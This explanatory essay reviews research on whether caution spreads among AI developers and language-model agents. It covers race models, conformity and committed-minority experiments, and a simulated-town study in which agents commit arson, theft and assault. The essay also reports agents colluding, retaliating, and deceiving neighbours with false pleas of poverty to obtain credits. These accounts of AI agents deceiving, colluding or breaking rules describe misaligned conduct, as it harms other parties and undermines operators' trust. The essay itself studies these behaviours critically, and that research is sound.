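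In a very long race, income from each step matters more than the prize, and conditional safety does much better than unconditional safety. With a speed of 1.5, the model's standard payoffs and no monitoring, conditional safety becomes risk-dominant at a disaster risk of 0.25, while unconditional safety does so only at 0.64. This comparison is too generous to conditional safety, because the payoff table leaves out the disaster risk that conditional developers face in rounds when they copy an unsafe rival. Including the full risk would raise their threshold from 0.25 to 0.50, still clearly below 0.64.

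### When some developers compete with many others

So far, every agent has been equally likely to meet every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) put the developers on a network, where each competes with and copies only its neighbours. On a square grid, where each developer has four neighbours, the results hardly changed.

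The results changed a great deal on scale-free networks, in which most developers have a few links and a handful of hubs have very many. The average was again about four links per developer. In a short race, unsafe development became less common across much of the dilemma zone, though it didn't disappear.

Hubs probably help caution spread because being copied eventually hurts unsafe hubs and helps safe ones. A hub takes part in more races than its neighbours, so it earns more in total and they tend to imitate it. When the neighbours of an unsafe hub become unsafe too, it has to share prizes with fast rivals that it used to beat. The neighbours of a safe hub stop beating it once they become safe themselves.

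The benefit depends on hubs, the developers with many links, earning more in total. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links, the benefit nearly vanished. Whether the result applies to real companies therefore depends on whether smaller firms imitate a large competitor because of its total profits or because of how well it does in each market.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some developers permanently safe. In a long race on a scale-free network of 1,000 developers, fixing the best-connected developer as safe was usually enough to make all the others safe. In a population without network structure, making a tenth of developers permanently safe had very little effect on the rest. A critical share is therefore hard to state without knowing which agents are cautious. Fixing the best-connected developer as safe also had a drawback by the model's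 own standard, because it made everyone safe even when the disaster risk was so low that developers would have earned more by taking it.

### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the race online for money. They recruited 471 participants, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338. Each person ran an imaginary company in one race against one other person.

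In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

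Only winners could lose everything, and their risk rose with the proportion of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. A winner who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting any data that people would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but from the second round on, both groups chose it 56% of the time on average. The researchers added a 10% group after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. The average in that group was 64%, a difference that was only just statistically significant. People's appetite for risk, tested before the race, didn't predict their choices either.

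People chose Safe 44% of the time in both the 60% group and the 90% group, which is surprising given the payoffs. If players could only be always safe or always unsafe, the adoption threshold for safety would be 68% in the first group and 3% in the second. If we treat 44% as the share of cautious players, imitation should push the first group towards Unsafe and the second towards Safe. But each person played only one race, so nobody could learn which strategy earned more and then copy it. The experiment shows how people respond to a rival, which is only one part of how caution spreads.

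The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Players' caution was conditional on what their rival did, which suggests that models with only unconditional strategies leave out an important part of how people behave.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This difference was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate was reversed, with those ahead more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn against interpreting the results as cause and effect.

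They also compared the results with an evolutionary model containing four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival after starting either safe or unsafe. When its agents respond strongly to payoffs, the model predicts that they play Unsafe 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels of risk, which is far from what people did. The model fit best when agents often tried strategies at random and β, which sets how strongly they respond to payoffs, was 0.01. At that β, an agent has only a 62% chance of copying a strategy that earns 50 units more, compared with 50% for one that earns the same. The model can therefore match the small differences between the groups, but mainly by making its agents fairly indifferent to payoffs, so it only weakly supports the idea that people would follow payoffs across a threshold.

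Among the four strategies, always choosing Safe was not stable at any of the three risk levels, because a rival could gain by choosing Unsafe once. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who does this against an always-safe rival and chooses Safe in the other rounds finishes half a step ahead and wins, with only a 10% chance of losing everything. The average payoff is about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. The stable strategy at 90% was to start safe and then copy the rival.

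In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same race with language models, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. Three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73% to 83%. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time, but they differed from one another far more than runs of the same model did. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, a response to risk that people had not shown.

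A sensible choice doesn't prove that a model has calculated the payoffs. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. In the models tested with different descriptions of the company's executive in the prompt, "very willing to take risks" raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points compared with "very unwilling". An operator could therefore change the share of cautious agents in a fleet by editing a sentence, without any agent copying another.

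### Price, law and reputation

A person buying a car probably cares more about the price, the insurance and the maker's reputation than about how often the car will lose its turn at a junction, and she doesn't look up the payoffs R, S, T and P. This is a serious objection to using the threshold formula as a forecast, but some of these considerations can go into the payoffs.

If caution lowers an agent's payoff by a further d per encounter, the threshold for caution to spread becomes (P − S + d)/((R − T) + (P − S)). In the worked example with a loss of 3, setting d to 0.5 raises the threshold from one third to one half, and setting it to 2 stops caution from spreading at all. A subsidy of 1 per encounter removes the threshold, so caution spreads from any starting share. *The partial adoption trap* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model of AI in healthcare. The tipping point for full adoption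 rises with the extra cost of adopting fully instead of partially. It falls when the benefit to the whole system is larger or when adopters keep more of that benefit.

*Trust or Check?* (2026) models AI developers and users, with the law as an expected penalty for unsafe development. Unsafe development is risk-dominant in this model whenever safety costs more than the expected penalty. If precautions cost a company $1 million and the authorities catch one offender in ten, the fine would have to exceed $10 million to outweigh that cost.

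Reputation is harder to include because it depends on what customers do. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models developers who make safe or unsafe products and users who decide whether to adopt them. Some users adopt every product, some adopt none, and others follow a media outlet. A careful outlet costs its followers a little and is right about a developer 90% of the time, while a careless one guesses.

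In one example, each adoption brings a developer 0.4, and making the product safe costs 0.2. With users who adopt everything, an unsafe developer earns 0.4 and a safe one 0.2. With users who follow the careful outlet, a safe developer averages 0.16 and an unsafe one 0.04. A safe product is therefore more profitable only if more than 62.5% of users follow the careful outlet, regardless of how many other developers make safe products.

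With the payoffs in this example, users do better by following the careful outlet than by refusing everything only if at least 30% of developers are safe. Once about 88% are safe, users do better if they stop paying for information and adopt everything. Unsafe developers can then return, which makes the careful outlet worth following again, and the population cycles.

These cycles continued when half of the developers were safe at the start, but when only 45% were, safety collapsed and users refused all AI products. If few users follow the careful outlet at first, the share of safe developers falls while the outlet's audience grows, and the outcome depends on whether that audience grows large enough in time. In a version where safety cost half as much and the careful outlet cost twice as much, 39% of more than a million starting mixes ended in collapse. Simulated small populations with random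 experiments could recover from a collapse, which is consistent with the idea that luck can carry a group past a threshold.

Part of the objection remains, because the replicator equation assumes many agents that decide separately, whereas a robotaxi company chooses one driving style for all its cars. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1), nobody penalises recklessness and caution dies out from any starting share. Suppose one company owns a fraction f of the agents and everyone else is reckless. If its agents are cautious, they average 3f, because they get 3 when they meet one another and 0 otherwise. If they are reckless, they average 1. The company therefore does better with a cautious fleet once it owns more than a third of all the agents, and the same threshold applies if everyone else is cautious. A single car owner in that population would still gain by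 being reckless.

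## When a minority can change how other AI agents behave

So far, caution has spread only when it earned more than recklessness. But language-model agents also copy what they see others do, as they did in Vaid's experiments on cheating, so a few agents that are always cautious might change how the rest behave.

Whether the change would outlast those few agents depends on how strongly each of the others responds to the group. Suppose that when one extra percentage point of the group becomes cautious, every other agent's chance of being cautious rises by half a point. That half point adds another quarter of a point, and so on, until the total change levels off at two points. If each extra point instead adds two more, the change grows until nearly every agent is cautious, and it no longer depends on the agents that started it. An influence threshold with lasting effects therefore exists only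 if each extra point adds more than one further point, at least over part of the range.

### A formula for conformity

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured this response in nine language models. Each agent chose between two options, and one formula fitted almost every case:

chance of choosing the first option = ½ × (tanh[b(m + h)] + 1)

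The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The group's balance, m, is 1 when everyone has chosen the first option, 0 when the group is evenly split and −1 when everyone has chosen the second. An agent's own leaning, h, is positive if it prefers the first option. Its conformity, b, is the slope of its response to the group at the steepest point. When b is 2 and the share of the group choosing the first option rises by one percentage point, an agent's chance of choosing it rises by up to two points.

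Let the first option be caution. In a large group luck averages out, and the balance stops changing once the agents' choices reproduce the balance they see:

m = tanh[b(m + h)]

On a graph, the solutions are the points where an S-shaped curve crosses a straight line with a slope of 1. If b is 1 or less, they cross only once, and the group ends up in the same state wherever it starts. If b is above 1 and the agents have no leaning, the curve and the line cross three times. The outer crossings are stable states, one mostly cautious and one mostly reckless, and the middle crossing is the tipping point between them.

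A leaning towards caution slides the curve sideways, which brings the reckless state and the tipping point closer together. They merge and vanish when the curve only just touches the line. The curve's slope at that point is exactly 1, which means that b(1 − m²) = 1, or m = −√(1 − 1/b). Putting this back into the equation gives the strongest leaning that a reckless majority can override:

largest h = √(1 − 1/b) − (1/b) × artanh √(1 − 1/b)

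Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. When b is 2, the result is 0.71 − 0.44, or about 0.27. The next table shows the effects of different leanings at that level of conformity.

| Leaning towards caution (h) | Agent's chance of being cautious in an evenly split group | Starting share above which caution takes over | Final cautious share if everyone starts reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 50% | 50% | 2% |
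| **0.1** | 60% | 40% | 3% |
| **0.2** | 69% | 29% | 6% |
| **0.3** | 77% | None needed | 99% |

At a leaning of 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group would choose caution more than two thirds of the time, but a group of these agents that starts out reckless stays reckless.

De Marzo and colleagues extend the formula to groups that include committed agents. With a b of 2 and a leaning of 0.1 towards caution, six committed cautious agents would flip a reckless group of 50, and the group would stay cautious after they left. It would take 15 committed reckless agents to flip a cautious group of 50. With a b of 0.8 and no leaning, no number of committed agents has a lasting effect. If committed cautious agents make up a fifth of everyone present, the cautious share among the others rises from 50% to 69%, then falls back to 50% when the committed agents leave.

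### Fifty agents that see everyone

In most of De Marzo and colleagues' simulations, 50 copies of the same model each held one of two opinions. The researchers repeatedly picked one agent, showed it a list of the other 49 with their opinions, and asked which opinion it supported. The agent had no memory, not even of its own last answer. The 100 pairs of opinions ranged from gun control versus gun rights to cats versus dogs.

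More than 60% of the pairs had two stable states for Google's Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for a small Gemini 2.5 model and 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. One pair set gender self-identification against biological sex classification. Evenly split groups of Gemma agents consistently moved to self-identification, but nearly all groups that began with 90% of agents favoring biological sex classification stayed with it.

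The researchers then added 35 committed agents to a group of 50 that favoured self-identification. The group changed sides and did not change back after the committed agents left. Those 35 were a large minority, at 41% of everyone present, though the change may have required fewer. For some pairs, committed agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 committed agents, or 82% of everyone present, had no lasting effect because the other agents' own leaning was too strong.

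The formula predicted these thresholds well across models, so the theory seems sound for agents in this setting. But the setting strongly favours conformity, because nothing was at stake and the list of other agents' opinions was almost the only information in the prompt. The S-shape appeared with all five wordings of the instructions that the researchers tried, but b and h changed enough that a pair of opinions could gain or lose its second stable state.

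### Twelve agents with short memories

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) studied a choice closer to caution and found that the group recovered. Twelve agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, met repeatedly in random pairs to review the same alert. Each agent either passed it to a person, the cautious choice, or closed it. Agents earned points for matching their partner's choice and remembered their last five encounters. After 15 rounds, committed agents that always closed the alert replaced some of the original agents.

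The researchers used those first 15 rounds to work out how an agent's chance of closing the alert rose with the number of remembered partners who had closed it. They then forecast how often the ordinary agents would close it after committed agents arrived. With no committed agents, the rate was about 53%.

| Committed agents among the 12 | Forecast closing rate | Measured closing rate |
|---|---|---|
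| **2** | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| **4** | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| **5** | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The forecasts were off by 0.6 percentage points on average, compared with about 3 points for a constant guess of 65%. In ten later tests, with groups of up to 48 agents, every forecast was too high, by up to 3.3 points.

The fitted response was too shallow to support a second stable state, which would require a slope above one. Its slope was at most 0.90, although the 95% interval, 0.78 to 1.02, extends slightly above one. Better evidence comes from 16 runs in which six committed agents stayed for either 5 or 30 rounds before ordinary agents replaced them. The closing rate returned to about 53% in both cases, so longer pressure did not have a larger lasting effect.

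Individual runs varied more than these averages suggest. Magistrali and Shani called a group "captured" if at least three quarters of its ordinary agents closed the alert for three rounds in a row. A few groups met that test without any committed agents, so a brief reckless majority in a group of 12 may be due to chance.

Committed agents had much less effect when the right answer was clear. When an explicit rule prohibited closing the alert, ordinary agents closed it about 1% of the time, rising to at most 5% when half of the group was committed. As with renewable energy, the group was harder to sway because it already leaned strongly one way.

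### Why one group flipped and the other recovered

Both results fit the theory that a lasting flip needs a slope above one, which only De Marzo and colleagues' agents clearly had. The choice of model probably explains some of the difference. Llama 3.1 8B, which was also one of De Marzo and colleagues' nine models, conformed less than the larger ones, and its groups had no second stable state on the question about gender. Incentives can't explain the difference, because only Magistrali and Shani rewarded agents for agreeing.

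The information the agents had may matter as much. In one experiment, they saw everyone's current opinion and little else. In the other, they saw a description of the alert, their own recent choices and the choices of their last five partners. Five encounters give only a noisy estimate of what the group is doing, so agents respond more gradually to changes in it. An agent that always followed the majority in a random sample of five would have a slope of about 1.9 in an evenly split group, whereas one that saw everyone would switch abruptly at the halfway point. A short memory therefore makes lasting change harder but doesn't rule it out.

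The experiments also differed in temperature, a setting that controls how often a model gives an answer other than its most likely one. Magistrali and Shani used 0.7. They calculate that their steepest slope would rise to 1.03 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 1.19 at 0.2, the setting De Marzo and colleagues used. They didn't test groups at those temperatures, and a slope slightly above one doesn't guarantee a second stable state. De Marzo and colleagues found that the responses of two larger models barely changed between 0.1 and 0.5, so temperature probably explains only a small part of the difference.

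### How many agents it takes to break a convention

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, also gave most of their agents a memory of five encounters, but these agents responded much more sharply. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each named a letter and gained points if the letters matched. Groups of up to 200 agents settled on one letter without a leader or any view of the whole group. In one set of tests with two letters, agents kept their letter 99% of the time if their first encounter was a match and switched 97% of the time if it was a mismatch.

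The researchers then introduced committed agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%. In experiments with people, which Ashery and colleagues cite for comparison, the share was about 25%. The committed agents stayed until the end, so the experiment doesn't directly show whether the group would have kept using the new letter after they left.

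The range is wide because the share depended on both the model and the letter. Groups settled on some letters more readily than others, even when individual agents showed no preference, and those letters were harder to replace. Groups running on Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the weaker of two letters even without any committed agents.

Magistrali and Shani found a similar gap between agents alone and agents in groups. Single agents closed two very similar alerts 39% and 34% of the time, but agents in groups closed them 26% and 54% of the time. An operator who tests an agent alone may therefore learn little about whether a minority could change how a group behaves.

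Researchers also define the critical share in different ways. For most of their models, Ashery and colleagues used the smallest share that converted the group within 30 rounds. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses the smallest share with at least an even chance of converting the group, estimated from 200 runs. A share that is certain to convert the group, but slowly, would meet the second definition but might not meet the first.

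Group size affects how predictable the outcome is. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how likely each model was to choose each of two words given every possible memory, which let them simulate groups too large to run directly. In small groups, early luck could lead everyone to settle on either word. In large groups that reached agreement, the same word always won. The size at which luck stopped mattering ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. If caution spreads the way a word choice does, a trial with 20 agents could settle on caution by luck even if a deployment of 20,000 would always settle on recklessness.

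In large groups, either word could still be stable once everyone had adopted it, as in the conformity model. The stronger word won from a fresh start because more of the possible starting mixes led to it. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, add that a convention may resist one alternative but be easily replaced by another, so no single critical share describes how stable a group is.

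### Learning from rule-breaking that paid

Agents often see both who made a choice and what it earned, so influence and payoffs can work together. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), eight agents running on Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, chose whether to collude. In one version, each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% otherwise, while agents that stayed out kept what they had. The agents played three rounds and saw everyone's choices and results from each round before starting the next.

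Collusion rose from round to round when success needed two or four colluders, but when it needed six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero. First-round choices therefore mattered a great deal, as they do in any game where players gain by matching each other.

Training the agents beforehand not to collude only slowed the spread. When collusion required four agents, one training method lowered the initial collusion rate from 77% to 57% and another lowered it to 36%, but collusion then rebounded. In one game with agents trained by the more effective method, five of the eight colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. The evidence is thin, because the initial rates appear to come from a single play of seven games, or 56 decisions, for each version of the model.

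An agent can also become less careful without another agent to copy. The same researchers trained a small model to use a programming tool on maths problems. After it worked through five easy problems that didn't need the tool, it used the tool on 17% of hard problems, down from 57%, and its accuracy on hard problems fell from 59% to 45%.

A third test suggests that giving one agent cautious instructions may not be enough to make it a committed agent when it is outnumbered. Eight agents bargained over a number, some with instructions to push it up and the others to push it down. Games in which at least one agent broke its instructions were most common when the split was seven to one, and the researchers think the outnumbered agent was especially likely to give way.

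### Has a cautious minority lifted a reckless group?

None of these experiments shows a cautious minority making a reckless group safer. The closest evidence concerns cooperation and generosity in games.

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had teams of five agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with each team discussing its move and then voting on it. Teams of ordinary agents running on Qwen3-14B cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Teams that included one "seed" agent, which the researchers had trained to cooperate and argue for cooperation, cooperated in 62.2%.

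Some of that rise comes from the seed's own vote, but after hearing a single seed, other members also switched to cooperation 61 times and away from it 28 times. When the seed could state its vote but not give reasons, cooperation was only 38%. This suggests that these agents were responding mostly to the discussion. Agents in the conformity model respond only to how many others hold an opinion.

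Part of the change lasted. When ordinary agents replaced the seed in one-seed teams that had settled into steady cooperation, the rate fell from 93% to 64%, still far above 24.8%. But the remaining members could see the results of earlier rounds, so they may just have been continuing a successful run. Hsing and colleagues suggest putting agents that have met a seed into a fresh game, which would show whether the agents themselves had changed.

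Seeds had less influence when agents met in pairs and nobody addressed the whole group. In a simulated economy of 100 agents, Hsing and colleagues measured how often ordinary agents completed trades with one another late in the simulation. The rate was 18% with no seeds, 10% when seeds made up a fifth of the population, 30% at two fifths and 55% at one half. Hsing and colleagues put the threshold at one half because ordinary agents became more cooperative overall only at that share. They tested only three shares, so the threshold is a rough estimate.

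The same method can spread uncooperative behaviour. One seed trained to argue for defection lowered cooperation from 62% to 13% in a group of agents running on Llama 3.1 8B.

In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether generous agents could influence others by example, without discussion. Ten agents repeatedly chose how much of their money to put into a shared pool, which the game tripled and divided equally. In the baseline condition, contributions fell by about 3 percentage points a round. Adding one agent that always gave everything almost stopped the decline among the others. With two such agents, the others' contributions rose slightly.

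However, the others also took advantage of the generous agents. Relative to what they expected from the group, they gave less than agents without generous companions. This resembles the moral hazard in the model of drivers and automated cars. When each agent then played one round with nine strangers, its earlier experience made no significant difference, except for GPT-4.1 agents that had met two generous agents while everyone's contributions were public. The agents took only a summary of their beliefs into the new group, so some of the effect may have been lost because they had forgotten most of what happened.

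Mixed groups don't always do better than uniform ones. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compared how long altruistic, selfish and half-and-half groups of agents survived. The altruistic group survived longest in a harsh environment, while the mixed group sometimes survived longest in a rich one. Survival times alone don't show whether the altruists changed other agents' behaviour.

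Nothing in the conformity model favours recklessness over caution, so a cautious minority could succeed wherever the agents' response is steep enough and their own leaning doesn't stand in the way. But Magistrali and Shani's committed agents always closed the alert, and nobody ran the opposite test with agents that always passed it to a person. Most of the other experiments concerned opinions, letters or points in a game. An agent that will change a letter to match its partner may not change its mind about deleting somebody's files. (The Emergence World study, discussed next, did observe different models in a shared town.)

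Many of the models were also small or are now old, including Llama 2, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. De Marzo and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller model in each of three families. The larger one usually conformed more, though the difference was large in only one family. If that trend continues, a minority will be able to shift groups of newer models more easily, toward either caution or recklessness.

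## What happened when different AI models shared one simulated town

Games about letters, alerts and shared pots are short and give an agent only a few possible moves. In spring 2026 Emergence AI, a startup that builds AI agents for businesses, ran a much longer and more open-ended experiment. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns, each with ten agents that spent up to 15 days working, voting, writing blogs and sometimes setting fire to buildings. In four towns, all ten agents ran on a single model, a different one in each town. The fifth town used a mixture of those four models. Comparing it with the others may show whether a model that is reckless among copies of itself behaves better among cautious models, and whether a cautious model behaves worse among reckless ones.

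### Life and death in the town

The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Every town had the same map of more than 40 places, the same 120 or so tools, the same rules and the same ten characters, including a scientist, an explorer and a conflict mediator.

Agents lost energy constantly and died if they ran out. To recharge, they had to go home and spend credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more at regular contests, where the agents voted on who had achieved the most. Agents could also propose deleting one another, and a proposal passed if 70% of them supported it.

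Akkil and colleagues counted a violation whenever an agent succeeded in punching another agent, stealing its credits or setting fire to a building. A thief took all the victim's credits, up to ten, and a fire closed a building for four hours, so either could endanger an agent that urgently needed to recharge.

The agents could read that these acts were crimes, but their instructions also gave them reasons to commit them. Each agent had to keep up its "influence", and the prompt listed punching as one way to do so. The conflict mediator's role included "physical confrontations", and the intelligence specialist was told to "take what you can". Akkil and colleagues included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas, whereas an operator who wanted a safe town would have left them out. The results therefore show how models respond to conflicting instructions, and the same models might commit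 far fewer violations in gentler roles.

### How each town turned out

The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the company's own summary of the study.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude** | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| **Gemini** | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| **Grok** | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 183 | 0 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 | 0 |
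| **Mixed** | 3 | 352 | 15 |

Violence broke out in the Grok town within hours. An agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor, which immediately punched back. About an hour later, a third agent, Flora, threatened Anchor and then robbed it. Five agents had committed violations by the end of the first day.

More violence did not mean more deaths, however. The Gemini agents fought throughout the 15 days, with 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts according to Verdict, yet all ten survived. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly harmed anyone, but Angelo (2026) reports in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* that they neglected their own survival. An agent can avoid every forbidden act and still fail badly, as the Waymo that stopped on US 101 did.

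The Claude town had no crimes and no deaths. Its agents also disagreed very little, casting 98% of their 332 votes in favour of proposals.

### The same models in mixed company

In the mixed town, three agents ran on Gemini, three on Grok, two on GPT-5-mini and two on Claude. The prompt did not identify which model ran each neighbour, so agents could judge their neighbours only by what they did.

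Comparing the mixed town's total directly with the Gemini town's would be misleading, because the two Claude agents took about half of all the actions in the mixed town, which alone would have made it more peaceful. A fairer method is to compare the mixed town's total with the number of violations expected if each model had kept the rate from its own town, where the rate is the share of actions that were violations.

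| Model | Rate in its own town | Rate in the mixed town | Actions in the mixed town | Violations expected at the old rate | Actual violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | 5.3% | 4.2% | about 5,200 | 276 | 219 |
| **Grok** | 4.6% | 0.4% | 2,277 | 105 | 10 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 0.4% | 0.5% | about 1,000 | 4 | 5 |
| **Claude** | 0% | 0.04% | 8,168 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | | | about 16,700 | 385 | 237 |

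Akkil and colleagues give the number of actions for Grok and Claude. For the other two models, the table divides the number of violations by the published rate, so the total of 385 is approximate. (The actual figures add up three columns in the paper's table of individual agents. Flora's 114 violations, for example, are 77 in a general column, 9 thefts and 28 arsons.)

The mixed town had 148 fewer violations than expected from its models' records, a drop of 38%. Grok committed 95 fewer than expected and Gemini 57 fewer, while the other two models committed slightly more. On the face of it, the reckless models became much more restrained and the cautious ones barely changed.

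### Other explanations for the drop

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but report figures from only one run of each. They say the general pattern was the same every time, though the numbers varied, and that the comparison doesn't establish cause and effect.

Each rate in the mixed town comes from only two or three agents, and agents on the same model differed widely. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the town's 237 violations, while the third, Anchor, committed three. Flora's rate was 7.8% and Anchor's was 0.6%, so the fall in Gemini's overall rate from 5.3% to 4.2% could easily be chance. The number of crimes per Gemini agent did not fall. It averaged 68 in the Gemini town, based on the company's total, and 73 in the mixed town. Grok's fall was much larger and also appears in the number per agent, which dropped from 18 to about three.

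Roles may explain part of the fall in Grok's violation rate. In the Grok town, the first day's fighting involved Blackbox, Anchor and Flora. Of these three, only Blackbox ran on Grok in the mixed town, where it committed nine of the model's ten violations. The other two Grok agents there were the scientist and the capability architect, whose instructions had much less to do with conflict. The comparison is therefore between an average over ten roles and an average over three fairly different ones. Akkil and colleagues reply that the model matters more than the role, because the risk researcher had a rate of 3.6% in the Grok town and 0.07% when it ran on Claude in the mixed town. That is good evidence that models differ, but it doesn't show that the role has no effect.

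The figures also cover different periods. Grok's 4.6% comes from the few days before every agent in its town died, and agents may behave differently when they are running out of energy.

Deaths also affected the mixed town. Its crime count rose steeply and then levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues suggest might reflect the emergence of restraint. Emergence AI links the levelling-off to the deaths of seven agents. Mira, one of the town's two most violent agents, was removed by a vote. According to ThePrint, citing The Guardian, other agents had drafted an "agent removal act", and Mira voted for its own deletion. The figure of 385 is already adjusted for the actions that dead agents never took, but it can't be adjusted for the effect on the survivors, who had fewer rivals to fight.

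The violation counts are somewhat uncertain. The paper gives 237 for the mixed town, while Emergence AI, the company behind the project, gives 352. The project's code page lists intimidation as a crime and the paper's definition leaves it out, which might explain the gap, although one of the 237 is itself a threat. The paper also gives Flora's arsons as 28 in one place and 56 in another. If the single-model rates include acts that the 237 leaves out, the fair comparison may be 352 with 385, a drop of only 9%.

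Even if the Grok agents did commit far fewer violations because of their neighbours, they may not have learned restraint from them. Akkil and colleagues credit the "low-violation majority" around them. Elsewhere they describe the same town as having a "high-violation majority", but eight of its ten agents rarely broke the rules. The conformity model would predict that agents copy the majority. A simpler possibility is that feuds had less chance to start. In the Grok town, an agent that threw a punch hit another Grok agent, which hit back. In the mixed town, only two of a Grok agent's nine neighbours ran on Grok. If violations came only from feuds between Grok agents, and agents met at random, their violation rate would fall from 4.6% to 1.0% without any change in their dispositions.

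Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping an agent's model and role the same, changing only its neighbours, and repeating the run many times. Stronger models would also be worth testing. Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper versions because each run was long, and all four are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Emergence AI has announced a second season with more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4.

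### Did the Claude agents turn criminal?

Emergence AI wrote that Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves, "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town. Verdict and others repeated this claim, but it is misleading.

Kade, the risk researcher, committed all three of Claude's violations, all against Flora on the tenth day. By then, Flora had burned down Kade's home and the public library, each of them twice by Kade's account. Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. Kade's other 4,119 actions included no violations, and Lovely, the other Claude agent, had none. By the paper's own definition, which excludes threats, Claude's correct total would be two.

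This looks like conditional caution, since Kade acted only against an agent that had repeatedly harmed it. Nobody in the Claude town burned down Kade's home, so its clean record there doesn't show how it would have responded. The numbers are also too small to show that Kade's behavior changed between towns. If Kade were equally likely to break rules in both, and violations occurred independently, it would still have about a one in four chance of completing its 1,826 actions in the Claude town without a violation.

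The episode still matters for anyone planning to rely on cautious agents, because retaliation can deter a reckless agent (see the discussion of conditional caution) but can also keep a feud going. Here the retaliation was also a crime, theft from an arsonist, and an operator might not want its agent to steal even in retaliation.

### Deception in the peaceful town

The Claude town had no violence, but its agents deceived one another. Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash search every logged action for lies, then checked its findings against the town's records. They confirmed 18 cases of false pleading in the Claude town, more than in any other town. Typically, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits and would shut down unless they sent it one, while the ledger showed that it had credits to spend.

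This counts as exploitation here because the agent benefits from its neighbours' readiness to help. Exploitation can therefore occur in a population without any recklessness. Generous neighbours may even make false pleas more worthwhile, though the study didn't test that.

The 18 cases of deception in the Claude town come from only a handful of episodes, because an agent that sent the same plea to five neighbours counted five times. The town also lasted much longer than some others. It averaged 1.2 cases a day over 15 days, compared with about one a day in the Grok town, which had four cases in roughly four days. In the mixed town, Gemini agents were responsible for 10 of the 12 confirmed deceptions and Claude agents for none. The search model flagged another 11 messages in the Claude town, but Akkil and colleagues left these out of the 18 because they belonged to declared experiments, in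 which agents spread false claims to see who would believe them.

All 29 of the search model's flags in the Claude town came after the first nine days, and this timing is more worrying than the total. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a town's first week may be enough to predict how it will turn out. That may be true of violence, but a one-week test would have missed this deception.

### One cooperator, a river and an orchard

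The mixed town had only one mixture of models, so it can't show how many cautious agents a population needs. Experiments with simpler shared resources come closer to showing this, and some use much stronger models. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put five agents in two games and told each one to collect apples for itself. They repeated each game five times on each of three maps. The agents kept notes between rounds but couldn't talk to one another.

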